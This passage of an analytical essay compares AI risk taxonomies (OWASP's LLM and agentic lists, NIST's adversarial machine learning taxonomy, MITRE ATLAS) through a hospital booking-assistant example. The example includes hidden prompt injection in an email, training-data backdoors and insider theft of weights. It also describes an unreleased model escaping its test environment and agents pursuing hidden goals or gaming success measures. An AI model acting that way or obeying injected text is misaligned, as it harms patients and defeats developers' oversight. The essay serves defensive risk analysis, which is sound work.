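# What AI risk taxonomies miss when they choose the application, the model or the developer as their unit of analysis

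## What a risk taxonomy is and how its unit of analysis limits it

A risk taxonomy sorts hazards into named categories. AI risk taxonomies range from ten-item checklists for programmers to databases with well over a thousand entries. They cover hazards such as discriminatory answers, false information, fraud committed with a model's help, and theft of the models themselves.

Every taxonomy also has a unit of analysis, the thing that poses or faces the risks it lists. For AI, the usual units are the application (a software product built around a model), the model itself, and the developer (the organisation that trains the model). Whoever draws up a taxonomy chooses a unit, openly or not, before writing the entries. That choice limits which entries the taxonomy can include, just as a list of the ways a car can break down would leave out a burglary at the car factory.

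### What taxonomies are for

*Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies* (2022) says that taxonomies serve to classify things, supply common terms, show how the things relate, reveal gaps and support decisions. A company can use an AI risk taxonomy to train its programmers, one category at a time. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, wrote its list of risks in language-model software mainly for people who design and build applications. Taxonomies can also help penetration testers, who play the attacker and guess where a system's flaws lie. Their results depend on how well they guess, and the computer scientist Matt Bishop says in UC Davis' *Lecture 24* (2026) that a classification scheme makes the search more systematic.

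An auditor can compare a company's policy with a taxonomy to find categories the policy doesn't cover. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) applies this method to OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It matches the risks OpenAI had prioritized for evaluation to the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 risks from the research literature. A buyer can turn the same categories into questions for suppliers. If a hazard has no category, none of the resulting lessons, tests, audit findings or supplier questions will cover it.

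A risk taxonomy does less than a risk assessment, which identifies hazards and then estimates how likely and how severe each one is. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) sets out these two stages for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes a hazard, which is a condition that can result in harm, from a risk, which is that hazard together with its probability and severity. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model whose text carries bias that harms some groups more than others. To describe the risk, the assessor adds a severity ("critical", since the text might lead to injuries to several people) and a likelihood ("occasional", a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten).

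Khlaaf objected to works that collate every possible harm of machine-learning models because they leave out how a harm applies to a particular system, how probable it is and how to find it. Borrowing from work on self-driving cars, Khlaaf proposed describing the operating conditions that designers built a system for and assessing hazards against that description. Without such a boundary, Khlaaf argued, a general model has so many possible applications that nobody can evaluate its risks. This is a serious argument for narrow units of analysis, but someone must still identify a hazard before an assessor can estimate its likelihood.

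Security specialists have long assessed risk at more than one level. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers assessments at the level of the whole organisation, a business process and a single information system. All three levels sit inside one organisation, whose managers can pass what they learn from one level to the next, whereas with AI the levels often belong to separate companies.

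### The application, the model and the developer

A language model is a program whose answers depend on a very large set of numbers, often billions, called weights. Training software sets these weights, rather than engineers writing them by hand. The model predicts the next piece of a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions the software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on fewer, more selective examples, which gives a trained model a new skill or manner. Developers fine-tune their own models, and some let customers do it too.

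The finished weights are a very large file. Anyone who copies it can run the model on other computers and fine-tune it again, for instance to remove the refusals that the developer trained into it. Many developers therefore keep the weights on machines they control and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the customer's software send text to the model over the internet and get text back. The customer cannot inspect the weights or the training that produced them. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

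The application level covers the product built around the model, including its prompts, data sources and tools. The model level covers the trained model, including its capabilities, behaviour and weaknesses. The developer level covers the staff, computers and procedures of the organisation that trains the model. A deployer is an organisation that puts a model or an application into use, often one that it did not train. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Weidinger and colleagues (2023) instead distinguish a system's capabilities, people's interaction with it and its effects on the wider world. These layers extend from the system to society, but none covers the company that developed the system.

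For example, a hospital (the deployer) might use a booking assistant that a small software firm built on a large developer's model, which the firm accesses through an API. When a patient emails, the firm's software combines its own instructions, the email and a list of free appointments, sends them to the model, and carries out the booking or cancellation that the model returns.

Four hazards serve as examples. In the first, someone sends the hospital an email with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to cancel other patients' appointments. In the second, an employee of the developer copies the model's weights and sells them. In the third, someone plants a backdoor by adding training examples that make the model behave normally until a certain phrase appears, then disregard the firm's instructions. In the fourth, a newer, unreleased version of the model that the developer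 is still testing gets out of its test environment and sends commands to computers elsewhere on the internet.

| Hazard | Who could see it | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a patient's email | The software firm and the hospital, which hold the emails and the booking records | The firm, by restricting what the assistant can do; the developer in part, by training the model to disregard such instructions |
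| An insider copies the weights | The developer, from its access logs | The developer |
| Somebody adds a backdoor in training | The developer, from its records of data and code; the firm only if a tester happens on the phrase | The developer |
| An unreleased version acts outside its test environment | The developer, and the owners of the computers it reaches | The developer |

The division is not perfectly clean. The hidden instructions also pass through the developer's servers, but the developer does not know how the hospital runs its bookings, so it will find it hard to tell a malicious cancellation from a genuine one. The firm cannot remove a backdoor from a model it does not hold, but it can limit the damage by having a clerk confirm every cancellation, which also works against the email. Neither the firm nor the hospital has any safeguard against the copying of weights, and they would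 not notice it because the assistant would keep working as before. The unreleased version does not involve the assistant, and the people it harms may never have bought anything from the developer.

### The classical requirements

By the 1990s, computer security researchers were setting out requirements for taxonomies to bring order to reports of break-ins. Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, wanted a scheme for incident reports, statistics and warning bulletins. Golling, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *On the Evaluation of Military Simulations*, list the properties the two asked for. Categories must not overlap, and the criteria must be clear enough that repeating a classification gives the same result. The scheme should also be comprehensible and useful, and keep to established terms. A longer list, which Yampolskiy and Govindaraju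 (2007) take from earlier work by Hansman, adds completeness, meaning that the scheme should have categories for the possible attacks. The core of the classical standard is that categories are exclusive and exhaustive and that classification is repeatable.

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) sets out a recent version of the classical requirements. It defines a taxonomy as reliable if different people classify the same things alike, and as comprehensive if it can categorise all objects within its target domain. A list of risks to applications may therefore be comprehensive and still have no place for an insider at the developer. The classical requirements give an author little help in choosing the domain, since even the most relevant one, usefulness, doesn't specify who the user is.

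Lindqvist and Jonsson deliberately took the viewpoint of the system's owner, which earlier schemes had not done, because they wanted to serve more people than system developers and vendors. They dealt with overlap by sorting each intrusion twice, once by technique and once by result. The email to the hospital would then have one class for the trick and another for the corrupted booking records. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region*, which covers how states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe sort cyber incidents, notes that in practice some incidents still fit no category and others fit several. Both problems make it harder for responders to decide what to handle first.

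### One flaw in several classes

Overlap between classes can have a deeper cause than careless drafting. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) compared three schemes for classifying security flaws with biological taxonomy, which gives each species exactly one place in the tree. Two of the schemes came from early research projects on operating systems, Program Analysis and RISOS (Research Into Secure Operating Systems), and the third was Taimur Aslam's scheme for flaws in Unix. They showed that two flaws could each fit several classes under all three schemes.

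One of the two flaws was in xterm, a program that opens a command window on Unix computers. Xterm let ordinary users save a log of their session to a file of their choice. Because it ran as root, the administrator's account, which can write to any file, it had to make sure that the user was also allowed to write to the chosen file. It first checked with the operating system whether the user could write to, say, /usr/tom/X, and then opened /usr/tom/X and added the log. Between these steps, an attacker could delete the harmless file and make the same name point to the system's password file. Xterm would then write the attacker's text into the password file with root's authority.

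Bishop's lecture classifies this flaw from the viewpoint of each program involved. At the level of the code, the classes come out as follows.

| Viewpoint | Class under Program Analysis | Class under RISOS |
|---|---|---|
| xterm | Improper change | Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialisation |
| The attacker's program | Improper deallocation or deletion | Exploitable logic error; violable prohibition or limit |
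| The operating system | Improper indivisibility | Inconsistent parameter validation |

The flaw is classified one way from xterm's side, because the meaning of a file name changed between the check and the use, and another way from the operating system's side, because another program could interrupt two steps that belonged together. The classification also changes with the level of abstraction. If the whole directory counts as a single object that programs read or write, the operating system's class under Program Analysis becomes improper sequencing, because a write took place in the middle of a read. One level higher, the class is improper choice of initial protection domain, because the attacker was able to write to the directory containing the log file.

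These differences matter because each class suggests a different repair, and often a different person to make it. "Improper change" suggests that xterm's programmers should fix their code. "Improper indivisibility" suggests a fix by the makers of the operating system, who could offer checking and opening the file as one operation. The class about protection domains suggests a fix by whoever sets the permissions on directories. Aslam's scheme uses a fixed series of questions to lead the analyst to exactly one class, but the class for xterm still depends on the viewpoint taken. Choosing a single class also hides the others that apply.

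Later work tried to manage the problem. Bishop's *Vulnerabilities Analysis* proposed breaking each flaw into small "primitive conditions" and searching systems for those. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software and hardware weaknesses, labels its entries by level of abstraction, so users can tell a broad class from a variant tied to one kind of product. MITRE's *Research Concepts* arranges that list by abstract behaviour, partly to help researchers find theoretical gaps in it.

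Like the xterm flaw, the email to the hospital can be classified differently depending on the viewpoint. To the software firm, it is untrusted text that the assistant failed to keep separate from instructions. To someone studying the model, the weakness is that the model follows instructions wherever they come from. The hospital may see an assistant with too much power over the appointment book. All three descriptions are correct. The insider who copies the weights is a different case. Bishop and Bailey could take each viewpoint in turn because all the programs ran on one computer and the flaw was visible from every viewpoint, but nobody at the software firm can take the viewpoint of the developer's storage servers. Their result therefore explains why a hazard can have competing labels, but only partly explains why it can have no label at all.

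### How a hazard drops out of a list

A taxonomy can omit a hazard because it lies outside the unit of analysis. A list of application risks, for example, has no natural place for the copying of a model's weights or for an unreleased version that leaves its test environment. Readers can usually learn this from the list's statement of scope, and the omission may be sound. A programmer at a software firm that builds applications can't act on an entry about background checks for the model developer's staff, and each such entry makes the list longer for the people who need it. The omission does harm when a hospital's purchasing department mistakes the list for a complete account of AI risk.

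In other cases a taxonomy seems to include the hazard but merges it into a category that changes its meaning. Suppose a taxonomy has an entry called "model theft", which describes outsiders who put millions of questions to a model through its API and train an imitation on the answers. A developer can hinder this attack, known as model extraction, by limiting how many questions each customer may ask. An insider who copies the weights has also stolen a model, so a reader will probably file that hazard under the same heading, but a limit on questions does nothing against an employee with access to the storage servers. Someone who compares only the headings of two lists will see a match, and will find the gap only by reading the definition and the countermeasures.

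The remaining possibility is that each list's writers assume another list covers the hazard. In the backdoor example, an application checklist may tell the firm to rely on its supplier. A model taxonomy may include backdoors as something to test for in the finished model, but leave the protection of training data to the developer's security department. That department may follow a general standard that has rules on server access but doesn't mention training data. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave nobody with instructions to check who can add examples to the training set. No single document shows this gap, so someone has to follow every referral to the list it points to and check whether the hazard is there.

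## Lists written for people who build applications

Someone who follows those referrals can start with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list for people who build applications on large language models (LLMs). In the 2023 edition, OWASP counted developers, data scientists and security experts among these builders, including those who write plug-ins, which connect a model to other services such as a calendar or an online shop. OWASP's "developers" are therefore mostly programmers at software firms, rather than the companies that train models.

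Steve Wilson, who founded the project, chose this audience deliberately. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Wilson conceded that these programmers may be fewer than ChatGPT's users. But they connect critical systems and data to "these external tools", so Wilson wanted them to learn of the risks first. On this view, the model is somebody else's product, and the reader's work begins after it has been supplied.

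### How 43 threats became ten

Wilson drafted the first version alone over a weekend in the spring of 2023. By the time version 1.1 came out in October, nearly 500 experts had joined, more than 125 of them as active contributors. They came from AI companies, security firms, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. According to OWASP, they brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 distinct threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Smaller teams then refined the ten entries and opened them to public review.

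John Sotiropoulos, a security architect in the project's core group, told Infosecurity Magazine that the team judged which threats were critical by how sophisticated each vulnerability was and how relevant it was to the way people use language models. Prompt injection came first because every builder faces it, whatever the model. Insecure Plugin Design came lower because it affects only applications with plug-ins. By that standard, a hazard nearly every builder faces tends to outrank one that only a few companies face, even if the rarer one would do more damage. Model Theft still made the list, in tenth and last place.

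A hazard could thus be missing from the final ten because it lies outside the application level, so nobody proposed it, or because somebody proposed it and it lost the vote. A reader can't tell which from the ten headings alone.

OWASP published its second edition, for 2025, in November 2024 and its third in August 2026. The table tracks each category across the three editions under its latest name. The 2025 numbering comes from OWASP, and the 2026 ranks come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by Invicti, a company that sells security-testing software.

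| Category | What goes wrong | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Text from a user or document makes the model act against the builder's intentions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | The application reveals personal data, passwords or trade secrets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs | 8 | 6 | 3 |
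| Supply Chain | A model, dataset or software component from outside is faulty or malicious | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning (2023: Training Data Poisoning) | Someone tampers with the data that shapes the model | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption (2023: Model Denial of Service) | Unlimited requests overload the service or run up its costs | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: Overreliance) | People or programs act on a plausible but wrong answer | 9 | 9 | 7 |
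| Hidden Context Exposure (2025: System Prompt Leakage) | Users extract instructions that the application sends to the model out of their sight | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in document search let one customer retrieve another's files, or let false documents in | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | Software passes the model's output on unchecked, for instance as a database command | 2 | 5 | 10 |
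| Insecure Plugin Design | A plug-in accepts unsafe input or lacks access controls | 7 | – | – |
| Model Theft | Someone gains access to a proprietary model or copies it | 10 | – | – |

The ranks reflect priorities, so a category can fall even if the hazard hasn't shrunk. Improper Output Handling dropped from second to tenth in three years, yet OWASP widened its scope in 2026 to cover, for example, programs that automatically fetch links in a model's answer. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told the software-security company ReversingLabs that the drop was "a relative move on a crowded list". If another urgent category is added, this one could drop off the list while remaining just as dangerous.

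Fixing the length of a list also encourages broad categories. Unbounded Consumption now covers disrupted service, ruinous bills and the cloning of a model through its answers. These harms affect the interests of three different owners, and someone who read only the heading would probably not guess that it includes cloning.

A software firm can apply most of the remedies itself. Eric, who writes on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, reviewed the countermeasures for all ten OWASP entries of 2026. For six of them, the main defence applies while the firm handles a single request. The firm limits what the model may read, checks its output and restricts what it can do. The firm counters Misinformation by checking answers and Unbounded Consumption by capping spending. The remaining two, Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning, concern models and data that may be flawed before any request arrives.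 These two entries come closest to the developer level, but their remedies are those available to a buyer, who can ask where a model came from and test what arrives.

### Votes and incidents in the 2026 edition

Until 2026, OWASP relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the new edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project used programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

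The practitioners' vote still counts for about 75% and the incident data for 25%. The project leaders defended this weighting by arguing that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the practitioners' judgement.

A simplified calculation with invented scores shows what the weights can do. Suppose that votes and incidents each give a hazard a score from 0 to 1, and that

final score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

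Practitioners worry more about the first hazard, which gets a vote of 0.9, than about the second, which gets 0.6. The first has no public incidents, so its final score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.675. The second has the maximum incident score of 1.0, so its final score is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.70, and it ranks above the first. Under this formula, a hazard with no incidents ranks above one with the maximum incident score only if its vote is more than a third of a point higher.

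OWASP probably didn't simply average the ranks. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that incident counts alone would have pushed prompt injection out of the top ten, so it ranked eleventh at best on that measure. It came first in the vote. With the vote weighted at three quarters and the incident data at one quarter, its average rank would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would average 2 if it came second in both and would take the top spot, but prompt injection stayed first. OWASP may have averaged scores in which prompt injection had a large lead, or it may have used the data more loosely. The project leaders said that the quarter weight could shift an entry "by a tier" where opinion and evidence were far apart.

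The incident data moved misinformation in the other direction, from ninth up to seventh. Practitioners had ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. Invicti's explanation is that many teams still think of a wrong answer as something a person reads in a chat window, when increasingly another program acts on it. In one of its examples, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

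Patel pointed out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data reflects harm that has already happened. Adding the two together gives a useful order of work, but not a risk assessment in Khlaaf's sense.

### What the incident record leaves out

In its 2026 edition, OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to security teams fighting it hard, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible. Precautions that work, such as strict fire rules, reduce the number of incidents, so a low count is a poor reason to drop them.

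But the count alone can't confirm this explanation. Testing it requires knowing how many attacks firms faced and how many they blocked, and public databases don't record failed attacks. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, the models' own resistance probably doesn't explain the low count, though limits that firms place around the models still might.

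There are at least two other possible reasons. First, public vulnerability databases were developed to record flaws in program code, while a prompt injection consists of ordinary language. Sotiropoulos said in 2023 that the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, the main public catalogue of software flaws, would have to change to accommodate such attacks. Second, some prompt injections may be classified by the damage they cause. When hidden instructions in an email cause an assistant to send out patients' records, the technique is prompt injection but the damage is disclosure, so classifying the incident by damage would put it in the second category. Lindqvist and Jonsson avoided this overlap by sorting each intrusion twice.

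Databases have a more basic problem with events inside a model developer, which is that outsiders may never learn of them. Users of a product consult a vulnerability database to find out which version has a flaw, so that they can repair or replace it. When an employee copies a model's weights, customers have nothing to repair, and the developer may have commercial and legal reasons not to publish the evidence in its access logs. A database of AI harms depends on somebody noticing a harm, and the hospital would notice neither copied weights nor a dormant backdoor. The other two hazards in the hospital example, the malicious email and the unreleased model that sends commands to other people's computers, are at least partly visible outside the developer, though the owners of those computers may not know whose model it was.

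OWASP's classifiers could not sort 1,075 of the 7,714 incidents because the records lacked detail. A brief public notice that a developer had "an internal security incident" would probably go unsorted for the same reason.

A low incident count can therefore mean that the hazard is rare, that firms defend against it well, or that nobody outside the firms sees it. For prompt injection, the vote helped OWASP decide between these explanations, because practitioners meet such attacks in their own work. Wilson had wanted the vote to do this, and said while preparing the second edition that the team was asking application-security experts about emerging risks "that may not be showing up in our data" (interview reposted by malware.news).

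This correction works only for risks that the voters can observe. Application specialists have little more information than the public databases contain about who can reach the weights at a large AI company. Suppose, again with invented scores, that they give such a hazard a vote of 0.2 and that it has no public incidents. Its final score is 0.15, and both parts of the method have missed it for lack of information. OWASP asked the voters about risks to applications, so their low vote isn't a mistake, but a reader would be wrong to take the low rank or the missing entry as evidence that the hazard is small.

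### A model as a component and as an actor

In 2026, OWASP explicitly defined the scope of its LLM list for the first time. The list covers a model that serves as a component of an application. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP published in December 2025, covers a model that becomes an actor, meaning it can use tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger further events. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition makes clear that neither list is complete on its own.

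The agentic list has ten entries, ASI01 to ASI10. In order, they cover hijacked goals, misused tools, abuse of identities and privileges, the agent's supply chain, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, failures that spread from one agent to others, abuse of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

To see how the boundary works in practice, suppose the firm builds the hospital's assistant in three steps, and at each step someone sends the same kind of email with hidden instructions.

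| Version of the assistant | What the email can cause | Entries in the LLM list | Entries in the agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts replies that a clerk reads and sends | A false statement in a draft | Prompt Injection, Misinformation | None needed |
| Changes appointments by itself | Cancelled appointments | Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency | Hijacked goals, misused tools |
| Also keeps notes for later sessions | A false note that affects other patients for weeks | Prompt Injection | Poisoned memory |

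The assistant changes gradually from a component into an actor. From the second step on, it falls under both lists and the firm needs both, because Excessive Agency, now third on the LLM list, is defined by what a model can do. At the third step, OWASP's revised entry on prompt injection also covers instructions that persist in memory. OWASP has added cross-references between the lists, and although the firm has to read some material twice, the overlap leaves few gaps at the application level.

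The boundary between models that answer and models that act helps less with the other three hazards. Moving from the first version to the third changes what the assistant can do to patients, but the firm learns nothing new about the developer's staff, training data or test environments. The boundary divides the application level without moving the line between the application and the developer.

The tenth entry in the agentic list, Rogue Agents, might seem to reach further. It covers agents that depart from their intended function or exceed their authority and act harmfully or deceptively. An attacker may have compromised such an agent, but the entry also includes agents that pursue hidden goals or exploit a badly chosen measure of success. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* counts rogue agents among the risks of autonomous behaviour. A backdoor or a habit of cheating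 that a model acquired in training could produce this behaviour.

The entry therefore covers some effects of bad training but barely covers the causes. OWASP concentrates on what happens after an agent starts to misbehave, and leaves the original compromise to other entries. The remedies suit an organisation that runs agents: keeping logs, isolating agents from each other, watching for unusual behaviour, and being able to shut an agent down and cancel its passwords. None of them covers how a developer could check who added examples to a training set.

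The unreleased model that leaves its test environment is a borderline case. It has tools and takes actions, so the developer's engineers could treat their test system as an agentic application and apply the entry to it. The entry's advice to isolate the system and keep a reliable off switch makes sense there too. But the engineers would have to realize that a list for application builders applies to them, and the advice doesn't cover matters such as how much testing a model needs before the company runs it internally.

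### The case for narrow lists

A list is useful only if someone can work through it. A firm that gives its programmers an hour of training can spend six minutes on each category in OWASP's list, but only about two seconds on each of the more than 1,600 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Sotiropoulos wanted OWASP's list to become more "actionable" for programmers, which would be hard if half the entries concerned other companies' buildings and staff.

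The software firm behind the hospital's assistant rents its model, so it has no weights to guard. In a list of ten, an entry on guarding weights would displace one on a problem that the firm's programmers can fix. The 2023 entry on prompt injection recommends giving the model only the access it needs, requiring a person's approval before it deletes or sends an email, marking outside text as untrusted, and treating the model itself as an untrusted user. A programmer can start on any of these the same day, without asking the model's developer.

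These measures also protect against causes that the list never names. The 2026 list tells builders to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. The clerk who confirms every cancellation, for instance, can catch plain errors as well as the effects of the email and the backdoor. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the identity-software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that nobody can guarantee that a model won't be fooled, but a firm can decide in advance what the model is permitted to do afterwards, and these permissions hold even though the model's answers vary. This is probably the best argument for the narrow approach, because a builder can limit the damage to patients without knowing everything that can go wrong at the developer.

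Practitioners still disagree about the remedy. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that giving an AI system less freedom to act also makes it less able to find and repair its own security gaps. Maccherone adds that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on each run, and would rather invest in detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. A firm that builds agents could adopt either policy, so the two sides can argue about what the same reader should do. A list written for everyone would make that argument much harder to settle.

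A narrow scope also makes the ranking more meaningful. OWASP's voters can compare prompt injection with improper output handling because they deal with both. To rank either against the theft of model weights, they would have to compare a routine problem at many firms with an event that could happen to only a few companies but might do far more harm. Application specialists have no special knowledge of such thefts, and the public incident record would not help them much.

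But the list is now read by more than the application developers it was written for. In July 2023, before version 1.0 had appeared, the US Department of Health and Human Services cited a draft in an advisory on AI and cybersecurity in the health sector. Wilson hoped that regulators would build on the list, and Sotiropoulos recommended it to technology leaders as a "useful compass" for working out which risks apply to their business. OWASP (2026) names architects, security teams and chief information security officers as readers of the 2026 edition, alongside developers. Like the software firm, a hospital's security chief can't guard the model developer's weights, but does decide which supplier to trust and what to ask before signing a contract.

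OWASP could do that without adding an eleventh entry. With the agentic list, it has already stated where the first list stops and named the document that takes over. A similar sentence about the developer level would take programmers a few seconds to read, and the security chief would know to look elsewhere. It would help only if the named document covered the hazard.

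## Taxonomies of models and of attacks on them

A hospital's security chief who looks beyond OWASP's lists will probably next find two public schemes for classifying attacks on AI models, one from NIST and the other, ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Both cover the model in more detail than OWASP's lists do, and both are based on the assumption that somebody is attacking it.

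### How NIST sorts attacks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out NIST's taxonomy of these attacks. They wanted security specialists and machine-learning researchers to use the same terms. From a literature of more than 11,000 preprints, they selected the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. They classify each attack along five dimensions. The table shows how these dimensions apply to the email with instructions for the hospital's assistant to cancel other patients' appointments.

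| Dimension | Main values | The email to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive (scores or sorts things, like a spam filter) or generative (produces text, images or sound) | Generative |
| Stage of the life cycle | Training or deployment | Deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Disrupt the service (availability), turn its behaviour to the attacker's ends (integrity), obtain restricted information (privacy), or get round limits on its use (misuse) | Integrity |
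| Attacker's access | Control of training data, of the model, or of documents that the model reads while running; or the ability to send it queries | Control of a document |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full (white-box), partial (grey-box), or little to none (black-box) | Black-box |

NIST calls this attack indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in the data.

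The sender can change the attack's goal by rewriting the email, while the other four values stay the same. An email that makes the assistant send out patients' records is an attack on privacy, and one that forbids it to use the appointment book is an attack on availability. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list indirect prompt injection under several goals. This overlap follows from sorting attacks by goal and by access separately, although it would be a flaw under the classical requirement that categories be exclusive.

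NIST's categories, however, have the same viewpoint problem as the xterm case. NIST calls a prompt injection direct if the attacker is the system's primary user and indirect if the attacker is a third party. When a patient hides instructions in an email, the attack is indirect if the hospital's staff are the primary users, but direct if the assistant exists to serve the patients who write to it.

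Access is probably the most useful of the five dimensions for a defender. Anyone who knows the hospital's address can send the email, so the firm has to limit what the assistant can do with it. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs control of the training data or the model, which the developer can restrict. Vassilev and colleagues point out that in generative AI, separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. But none of their five dimensions records which organisation holds the access an attacker needs.

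NIST's lists of attacker access also differ between the two types of system. The list for predictive AI includes control of the source code, meaning that an attacker can alter the training program or a software library it uses. The list for generative AI omits this. NIST notes that many attacks on predictive AI also apply to generative AI, so a reader of both halves can infer that this one does, but someone who uses only the generative half could overlook an engineer who tampers with the code that trains a language model.

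Vassilev and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding computers to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. An insider who copies a file of weights from a server therefore falls outside it. Their diagram of a model's life cycle lists cybersecurity and insider threats among the matters "not shown". They are open about this limit, but the security chief still needs another list to cover such a theft.

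### Attacks as sequences in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. Both use a matrix in which each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's purpose at a given moment, and the entries are techniques for achieving it. NIST gives an attack one set of values, while ATLAS breaks it into steps, of which the email to the hospital involves at least four.

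| Step | Tactic (why) | Technique (how) |
|---|---|---|
| The sender writes the instructions in white on white, so that staff won't notice them | Defence evasion | Prompt obfuscation |
| The email arrives, and the model follows the instructions | Execution | Prompt injection |
| The assistant uses its access to the appointment book | Execution | Agent tool invocation |
| Patients lose their appointments | Impact | External harms |

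A defender needs to break the sequence at only one point. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human supervision, and to look for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. In the hospital's case, the chokepoint is the third step, because attackers can phrase and hide instructions in many ways, but every version has to go through the appointment book, where the clerk's check can stop it.

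ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE (2021) launched the website with 16 tactics and 30 techniques, and took 14 of the tactics from ATT&CK. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies. Version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, and by May MITRE had switched to monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date. Much of the growth concerns agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) describes techniques that MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, including a "triggered" prompt injection, which an event in the victim's own system sets off, such as the arrival of an email that starts up the hospital's assistant.

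ATLAS took many of its tactics from ATT&CK, so it can also describe conventional attack steps, such as stealing a password, that NIST leaves to other taxonomies. An investigator can therefore use ATLAS alone to trace an intruder's path from an employee's account to the model.

In the autumn of 2025, MITRE began to label each technique in ATLAS by the strength of the evidence for it. "Feasible" techniques have worked in an academic setting, "demonstrated" ones have worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" ones have appeared in actual incidents. Under OWASP's method, a hazard without public incidents loses up to a quarter of its score. The ATLAS labels avoid this one difficulty, because a technique can be listed on laboratory evidence alone and readers can see that nobody has yet reported it in an actual incident.

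Someone still has to propose a technique before ATLAS can include it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits a joint project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The project's sixteen outside contributors are mostly banks, security firms and other companies that use or protect AI systems, though they include Microsoft, which also trains models. They know a great deal about attacks on deployed AI but are less likely to see what goes wrong inside a company while it trains a large model.

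### Hazards without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. ATLAS also leaves them out, because every technique in it must be listed under an attacker's goal. If the assistant misreads a date and cancels an appointment, the patient suffers the same loss as in the attack, but neither scheme covers the error.

The unreleased model that leaves its test environment is harder to classify. NIST's index has an entry called "Misaligned Outputs", which describes attackers who use malicious documents to turn a system's output to their own ends. A reader who compares only headings would probably file the escaped model there, because "misaligned" usually describes a model that pursues something other than what its developer intended. But the entry's countermeasures are meant for a well-behaved model that somebody has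 misled, so they don't help a developer whose model misbehaves without an attacker.

An investigator could instead treat the model as the intruder and describe its actions in ATLAS's terms. Many techniques would fit, because a program that uses a stolen password leaves much the same traces as a person who does. But MITRE built ATLAS for attacks on AI systems, not attacks by them, and the investigator would have to assign a purpose to each step. A human intruder's purpose is usually clear, but a model may access a forbidden computer either to pursue a hidden goal or because it ignored a restriction while persisting with its assigned task. The developer would need a different remedy in each case.

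Other harms arise only in use. Suppose the assistant answers every email correctly but asks more follow-up questions of patients who write in broken English, and some of those patients give up. Nobody has attacked the system, and a tester who reads the answers one by one finds nothing wrong. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares what happens to different groups of patients.

### Where evaluators looked

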